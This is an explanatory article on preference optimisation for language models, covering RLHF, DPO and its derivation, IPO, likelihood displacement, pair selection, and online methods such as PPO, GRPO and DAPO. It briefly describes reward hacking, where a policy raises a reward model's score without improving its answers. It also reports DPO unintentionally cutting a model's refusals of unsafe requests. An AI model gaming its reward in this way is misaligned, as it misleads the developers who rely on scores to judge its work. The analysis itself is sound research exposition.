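# Offline and online preference optimisation for language models, and the skills that are hard to reward directly

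## How a language model is trained on preferences

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it to a chatbot after the model has learnt to predict text from the web and to imitate examples of good answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly.

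Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces training on human preferences to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who trained game-playing programs on human choices between clips of Atari play. OpenAI applied the approach to general instruction following in 2022 with InstructGPT, and ChatGPT used nearly the same method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, is much simpler to run because it trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without training a second model. Whether DPO has drawbacks in return depends largely on whose answers the model learns from and when those answers are judged.

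### Policies, prompts and responses

A language model takes in some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The text that goes in is the prompt, $x$, and the text that comes out is the response, $y$. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole response:

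$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written, and $\pi$ is the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Most preference methods instead treat the whole response as one action, which receives one score at the end.

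A policy is a probability distribution over responses, so the same prompt can produce different responses on different tries. Training moves probability from some of these responses to others.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model, which has been trained only on web text, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with a question about the capital of Germany. The knowledge is usually in the model, however. When asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors and a gambling law.

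Supervised fine-tuning is the usual remedy. Developers gather prompts with good responses and continue next-token training on them, but count errors only on the response, so the model learns to answer questions rather than predict what users will ask. Recipes from around the time of ChatGPT used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other language models. Preference training normally starts from the fine-tuned model. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how far the policy has moved.

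Training by imitation is limited because each example raises the probability of one particular response, token by token, and contains no information about which other responses would have been nearly as good or much worse. It also requires someone who can write the good response.

### Why collect comparisons

In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and both wrote competent verse. Such a request has no correct answer to check against, unlike a question about a president's name, but a reader who could not have written either poem can still pick a favourite. Preference training relies on the fact that judging is easier than writing, for both people and AI models.

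An annotator, human or machine, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, forming a preference pair. "Chosen" means only that the response was judged the better of the two, so both may be wrong or both right. This process loses a good deal of information. For example, Anthropic's early annotators recorded the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred.

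### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, and the data hold only wins and losses. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, connects the two. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference. In the notation of Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*:

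$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one response has reward 3 and the other has reward 2, the gap is 1 and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the response with the higher reward wins 73% of comparisons. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Only the difference enters the formula, so rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, and a single reward has no meaning by itself. The comparisons also don't determine how a response to one prompt should score against a response to another, because both responses in a pair always answer the same prompt.

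To build a reward model, developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small output layer that reads off a single number at the end of the response. They then train it on the preference pairs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. With a gap of 1 in the right direction the loss is 0.31. With the same gap in the wrong direction it is 1.31, so a pair in the wrong order pulls harder on the model's parameters than a pair in the right order. One pass through the data is common practice, because further passes tend to overfit. The finished reward model can score any response to any prompt, including responses that no annotator ever saw. This is why it is useful, and also why it can go badly wrong.

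The assumption of a single hidden quality is strong. Raheja and Pochhi point out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, when different features decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ in their preferences, and pairwise data alone is not enough to identify the groups they fall into. If half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones, the fitted difference in quality between a short and a long answer will be close to zero, as it would be if everyone found the two equally good.

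### The objective: reward minus distance

With a reward model in hand, the aim of training fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The term on the left is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's responses to prompts drawn from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over prompts and the policy's own responses to them. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the divergence, so a change that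 adds one unit of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than $\beta$.

Training penalises the policy's distance from the reference model for two reasons. First, the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that maximises its score without restraint tends to produce responses that score well but read badly. Second, as Raheja and Pochhi note, without the penalty the best policy in theory puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response to each prompt, so minority preferences are lost.

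The objective has an exact solution, which shows what $\beta$ does:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that rises with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. At $\beta = 10$ the better response gets a probability of 52%, at $\beta = 1$ it gets 73%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it gets more than 99.99%. Rescaling is infeasible for a real model because it requires a sum over every possible response, so practical algorithms have to approach the solution in other ways. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, shows how DPO does this by rearranging the formula.

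The divergence can also be used to compare training methods. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares how good a policy each method produces at the same divergence from the starting model.

### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse

The expected reward is an average over responses that the policy generates. Training methods differ most in whether they sample any such responses. The terminology is muddled, partly because "online" and "on-policy" usually apply to the same methods.

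Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, call training offline if the responses and their labels were collected beforehand and the set stays fixed. Training is online if the current policy writes the responses and a judge labels them during training. Semi-online training falls between the two: the model that generates responses is updated periodically rather than at every step.

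Responses are on-policy when they come from the model being trained and off-policy otherwise, and the difference can be measured by the probability that the model assigns to them. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from *UltraFeedback*, a public preference dataset with responses from many models, and compared the dataset's responses with responses from the models about to be trained. The model's own response was more probable in 84% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the model. A model trained only on the dataset therefore learns mostly about text that it was less likely to write.

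Guo and colleagues identify two sources of this mismatch. The dataset may come from a different model, and the policy changes as it trains. By their strict definition, even pairs sampled from the policy's starting checkpoint become off-policy after the first update. Lambert describes a looser usage, in which responses from the same family of models count as on-policy. A workable compromise is to treat responses as on-policy if they come from the policy being trained or a very recent copy of it.

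Most methods are either online and on-policy or offline and off-policy, but a method can be online without being fully on-policy. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, define online training as a series of rounds. In each round, the current policy generates one response and a different sampling policy generates another for comparison. The new pair is added to all the earlier ones, so the data include new responses each round but are only partly on-policy.

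A more common case comes from engineering. Ordinary online training generates a batch of responses and waits for the longest to finish before updating the policy, which leaves expensive hardware idle. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposed running generation and learning at the same time, so the model trains on responses from a slightly older copy of itself. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), discussing earlier work by Noukhovitch and colleagues, labels this online but off-policy. In 2024, Guo and colleagues remarked that the combination was rare. By 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues described asynchronous training in *Stable Asynchrony* as increasingly central to scaling up this stage, and tested it with responses up to 128 steps out of date.

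The remaining distinction is whether a method uses a separate reward model. Online training needs some source of judgement, but this does not have to be a reward model. Guo and colleagues sampled two responses from the current policy at each step, asked a larger language model which was better, and applied the DPO loss to the resulting preference. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the final result instead. Using a reward model also does not remove the problem of stale data. The reward model has usually learnt from comparisons between some other model's responses, so during training it scores text unlike the text it learnt from.

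The table classifies five methods by these distinctions. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF. Rejection sampling draws several responses per prompt and fine-tunes the model on those that score best. Iterative DPO runs DPO in rounds, with new preference pairs for each round.

| Method | New responses during training? | Whose responses? | Separate reward model? |
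|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | Often other models' | No |
| Rejection sampling | Once per round, before fine-tuning | The checkpoint that starts the round | Yes |
| Iterative DPO | Between rounds | The latest checkpoint | Usually |
| PPO | Yes, batch by batch | The current policy | Yes, in classic RLHF |
| DPO with an online model judge | Yes, at every step | The current policy | No |

Some would fill in the middle rows differently. Guo and colleagues mark iterative DPO as simply online and on-policy, which seems generous because the pairs stay fixed within a round while the policy moves away from the checkpoint that generated them.

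### Two open questions

In most reinforcement learning, an online learner gets new facts from its environment, such as the score in a game. In RLHF, as Tang and colleagues stress, fresh samples are scored by a reward model that has learnt from the same comparisons an offline method trains on directly, and no person adds judgements along the way. Online training also takes more computation, because it involves training the reward model and generating responses throughout. If it still produces better policies, the benefit must come from something other than extra human information.

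The other question is what to do when no good score exists. Lambert gives a variant of the goldfish request in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter, but not whether the poem is any good or whether the goldfish in it is an optimist. A reward model will score those qualities too, but a policy can learn to raise the score without writing a better poem.

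## Training on a fixed set of comparisons

The most direct way to use a set of preference pairs is to train the policy on them without generating any text, as DPO does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the objective of classic RLHF, which is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. It uses the exact solution to this objective, even though nobody can compute that solution for a real model.

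### From the objective to the DPO loss

Lambert sets out the algebra line by line. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms of the objective fit into one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

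This would be the KL divergence between the policy and the denominator, if the denominator were a probability distribution. Its values do not add up to one, so we divide them by their sum:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

The correction adds only the term $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is the solution given earlier, now with the rescaling written out:

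$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

Rafailov and colleagues did not try to compute $Z(x)$. They took logarithms and solved for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Read this way, the formula gives the reward for which a particular policy is the best one. It still contains $Z(x)$, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

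$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

In the earlier example, two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. The log-ratios of these probabilities to the reference model's 50% are 0.38 and −0.62, each 0.62 below the true reward. That shortfall is $\log Z(x)$. Because it is the same for both responses, it cancels when one log-ratio is subtracted from the other, which leaves the original reward gap of 1.

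Leaving out $Z(x)$ loses no generality in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. They also prove that for each such family of reward functions, there is a policy that can express it. The language model therefore also acts as a reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as its implicit reward.

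### What each training step does

The gradient of a loss shows how a small change in the model's parameters would change it, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. For DPO the gradient on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,(g_c - g_r), \qquad w = \sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the chosen and rejected responses, and $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the implicit rewards of the same two responses. The difference $g_c - g_r$ pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The weight $w$ sets how hard. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. Once the chosen response leads by 1 the weight drops to 0.27, and at a lead of 4 it is 0.02. A pair in the wrong order by 1 has weight 0.73.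 In a version without the weight, Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate.

This step does not measure how far the policy has moved overall. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training.

### Certain preferences and IPO

The constraint can lose its effect even at the optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair of responses where people always prefer the same one. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a 100% win rate only with an infinite reward gap, so the best policy never gives the losing response, whatever the value of $\beta$.

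People rarely all prefer the same response, but small datasets make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer A to B and the dataset holds only one judgement on that pair, there is an 80% chance that A's recorded win rate is 100%. A separate reward model gives some protection, because in practice developers regularise it and its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

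Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows. The IPO loss is lowest at a gap of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$, and rises beyond it. Suppose there are two responses, equally likely at first, and one is always preferred. The best IPO policy gives the preferred response 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 51% at $\beta = 10$, while DPO goes to 100% in both cases. IPO's drawback is that every pair has the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this strengthens the training signal on pairs where the two responses are close and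 dampens it on pairs where one is clearly better.

The original tests of IPO used toy problems with three or four possible actions. Its results on language models are mixed. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. IPO scored 3 percentage points higher than DPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 2.5 points lower with the 7-billion-parameter model.

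### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can reduce it without making the chosen response any more likely. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and this pair:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −40 | −43 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −42 | −55 |
| Margin between implicit rewards | 0 | 1.0 |
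| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 |

The log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 3 and that of the rejected one by 13, so the margin is $0.1 \times (-3 + 13) = 1.0$. The loss has improved even though the chosen response is now about 20 times less likely than before, since $e^3 \approx 20$. A policy that raised the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and lowered the rejected one's by 5 would have the same loss. IPO has the same problem because its target is also a gap, which a fall of 3 for the chosen response and 8 for the rejected one would meet exactly.

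In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses both fall. The lost probability must go to other responses. Displacement is benign if those are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. It is probably benign quite often, since developers have trained many useful chatbots with DPO.

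The catastrophic kind is easy to produce, however. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with in one word. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and forms of "Yes" were among the words that gained the most probability.

Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses in the pair were refusals. Training made one refusal less likely in favour of a similar one, and compliance became more likely as a result. All the pairs were sampled from the model itself, so using on-policy data does not by itself prevent this problem.

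Similarity is the cause that Razin and colleagues propose. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next token. If two responses have similar embeddings, an update that pushes one down tends to drag the other down with it. Whatever the two have in common cancels, and the remaining difference may point towards something unrelated or opposite, as from "No" minus "Never" to "Yes". They measure the similarity with the CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) score:

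$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

Here $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, grouping pairs with similar scores. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in sets with higher scores, and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. Earlier work had suggested that the cause was the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, but this number did not predict the changes.

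*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of the rejected response moves probability from almost every response to the one the model was already most confident in. It also reports an argument that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. The low-scoring sets of Razin and colleagues are evidence that this is not inevitable.

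In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) attribute the falling probability of responses in the dataset to the penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, which penalises changes in probability only for the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policies under that objective give every response in the dataset at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original probability.

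These accounts are compatible. Displacement matters most where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several reports that DPO tends to weaken mathematics and reasoning. It attributes this to the small number of correct responses to such problems, which means that probability lost by those responses mostly goes to wrong ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen responses in a held-out test set also became less likely, so the effect is not limited to the training pairs.

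### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. The trained model was rated better than the starting model by GPT-4 in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, strengthens the pull towards the reference model on any response whose probability has dropped, and its win rate stayed near 51% throughout. SquaredPO's only gain was robustness to extra passes, since DPO did at least as well after one pass and neither method improved much on the starting model.

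Another common remedy adds an ordinary fine-tuning term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that such a term largely stopped the chosen response from becoming less likely, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target. Razin and colleagues compared the extra term with filtering in the refusal experiment. The term prevented the drop in refusals, while training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length) raised refusals further. Keeping more than 15% of the pairs made refusals drop again.

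Researchers have also proposed many new losses, but the evidence for them is weak. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) tests an addition meant to preserve the chosen response. On Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average benchmark score from 24.3 to 36.4. SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model, already scored 36.4 without the addition and gained only 0.01 from it. DPO's large gain seems to come from fixing one failed run.

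Li compared DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. Two of the variants were designed to counter displacement. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 19 was significantly better than plain DPO, though one scored 4 points higher. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points, but ranked first at 7 billion parameters, so rankings at one model size don't reliably carry over to another. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found no consistent gain from four variants in writing product reviews. On this evidence, selecting better pairs is a more reliable way to improve results than changing the loss.

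### Where the pairs come from

In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the starting model writes two responses to each prompt and people mark the better one. Rafailov and colleagues expect most users to take an existing public dataset instead, with responses from some other model. They then recommend first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred responses, so that the reference model at least resembles the source of the data.

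Most later datasets use a language model as the annotator. For UltraFeedback, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4 judged the answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the Tülu 3 recipe, which is similar but larger in scale. Strong models answered 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scored the answers, and the developers paired each prompt's highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

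Geng and colleagues then removed the judge and the strong models altogether. They took the same prompts, had a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters write every chosen response and had its sibling with 1.5 billion write every rejected one. No one checked which was better. Model size stood in for quality, and it agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts 80.5% of the time. They used these pairs to train the same 8-billion-parameter model that Tülu 3 starts from:

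| Training data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The Qwen 3B model that wrote the "good" examples scores 57.5, well below the trained model, and imitating those examples can't produce a gap like that. In a related test, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chosen responses from weaker models cut its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 64.5.

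### What makes a pair useful

Geng and colleagues attribute the gain to the difference in quality within each pair, the "delta", and illustrate this with a small experiment. A model's answers initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, at which point nearly every word was a heading. The policy had learnt to add headings, and nothing in the pairs indicated how many were enough.

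The result is a concern for anyone who builds such datasets. If a larger model's answers are also consistently longer or more heavily formatted than a smaller model's, DPO will presumably amplify those differences as readily as it amplifies correctness.

Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference needs to be by building 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models, and having GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap in ratings reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered much less. Raising it helped until the responses were about as good as those of the model being trained, and added little after that.

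Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones from a smaller model, with 32 or 14 billion. During training, the probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell. A pair of excellent answers can therefore be worse training data than a pair of mediocre ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model got worse because training lowered the probability of answers much better than its own. The responses in each pair were also close in quality, which fits the similarity account of displacement, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

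Both lines of work suggest using pairs whose responses differ clearly in a quality the developer wants to strengthen, and whose chosen response is not far below the current model's level. Developers have applied this advice. Lambert reports that the open model Olmo 3 was trained with chosen responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

### What a fixed dataset saves

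Generating text is slow because a model writes one token at a time. Scoring an existing response is much faster because the model can process all its tokens at once. DPO needs only four scores per pair, the log-probabilities of each of the two responses under both the policy and the reference model. Its loss takes about four lines of code.

DPO also keeps fewer models in memory than classic RLHF with PPO, which holds the policy, the reference model, a reward model and usually a fourth network that estimates future reward. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Because the reference model never changes, a program can compute its log-probabilities once, save them and unload the model, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. In Li's experiments, each offline run used one GPU and each online run used two.

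Developers still have to collect the pairs, but only once, and they can then inspect the file and use it for any number of runs. Razin and colleagues found the pairs responsible for displacement by running the model over the dataset once, and Geng and colleagues could replace GPT-4o's labels with the size rule without changing any responses. In online training, each run produces its own responses, so changing one part of the setup also changes the data.

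Fixed data makes runs easier to repeat, but results still vary with the random seed. Some of Li's offline runs gave identical results under different seeds because a software bug ignored the seed. After the fix, DPO's accuracy at 3 billion parameters averaged 14.4% across two seeds, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so a lead of a point or two in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better.

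The drawback is that the dataset stays the same while the policy changes. In the refusal experiment, compliance with unsafe requests became more likely during training, and for most prompts the dataset contained no compliant response that training could make less likely. A method that samples from the current policy would at least have produced these bad answers, and a judge could then have given them low scores. Theories of "coverage" generalise this point, and running DPO in rounds with new pairs is one way to address it.

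## Training on the model's own fresh responses

Online training can catch bad answers that a fixed dataset leaves out, but the developer has to generate and score text throughout the run.

### One step of the loop

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe online training as a repeated cycle of generating, evaluating and updating. One step goes like this:

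1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score every response with a reward model, a checking program or a model judge.
4. Turn each score into an advantage, which is how much better the response did than expected for that prompt.
5. Adjust the parameters so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

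The system then copies the new parameters to the machines that generate text, and the next step begins.

Step 4 is there because raw scores make a noisy training signal. If a reward model scores the responses to one prompt between 5 and 7, strengthening each response in proportion to its score pushes up even the worst one whenever the policy happens to sample it. This evens out only over a very large number of samples. With advantages $A$ in place of scores, the plain update follows the batch average of

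$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

### PPO: a clipped ratio and a value model

Fresh responses are expensive, so developers would like to take several update steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing this with the plain update often changes the policy destructively. PPO compares the policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the copy that generated the batch. For each token it computes a ratio $\rho$ and maximises a clipped objective:

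$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. For a token with an advantage of +1, the objective grows with the ratio up to 1.2 and is flat after that, so it doesn't reward raising the token's probability by more than 20% on one batch. For a token with an advantage of −1, the objective is flat once the ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum in the formula makes the clip one-sided. If other updates have pushed the first token's ratio down to 0.5, the objective is 0.5 rather than the clipped 0.8, so training can still raise its probability.

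Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, largely because one task went very badly. Replacing clipping with a penalty on KL divergence gave 0.74 at best. The policies were tiny networks, so this is only indirect evidence about language models.

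PPO calculates advantages using a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the text so far. In the simplest form, the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. For language models, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward at each token. This penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model over the whole run, while clipping limits how far it moves from a copy made moments ago.

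### GRPO: the group average

The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because it has to predict the score at every token, while the reward normally arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives both reasons for dropping the value model and introduces group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected score.

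Suppose four responses to one prompt score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0, so the advantages are +1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Training makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely. The second response scored the average, so it has no effect. If the other three had all scored 0, its advantage would have been +0.75. Every token gets the advantage of the whole response, so training also reinforces a mistake in an otherwise good answer.

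The original formula then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.61 here and gives +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) omit this division in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. With the division, scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005 give the same advantages as the scores above, although differences that small between a reward model's scores are probably noise. When scores are pass-or-fail, dividing also gives passes a larger advantage when they are rarer. A single pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of four passes gets 1.

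GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but subtracts the KL penalty directly from the objective instead of from the reward. The clip probably had very little effect in the DeepSeekMath runs, which sampled 64 responses per question and updated the policy once per batch. At that update, the policy is still identical to the copy that generated the responses, so every ratio is 1.

### When every response gets the same score

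If all the responses in a group pass, or all fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group takes as much compute to generate as any other, but its scores provide no training signal. Any KL penalty in the loss still applies, so such a group can at most pull the policy back towards the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports this in training on 190 maths problems that the starting model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts.

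If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of eight responses contains both passes and failures with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. This is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 57% when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and 8% when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. In five GRPO runs, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that groups were uniform (all passes or all failures) 68% of the time for prompts classed as unlearnable, 53% for learnable ones and 21% for easy ones. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their maths prompts in each batch because the groups were uniform.

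The most useful prompts are therefore those that the current policy solves about half the time, and these change as the policy improves. *DAPO* (2025), a GRPO-based training system, found that the number of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch. It therefore generates responses for extra prompts, discards the groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full.

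This keeps the batch informative, but generating the discarded responses still takes time. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) found that training steps took about 50% longer with DAPO's filtering than with its own method, which splits sampling into a pilot stage and a main stage. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids generating the discarded responses by predicting each prompt's success rate beforehand and keeping only prompts with intermediate rates.

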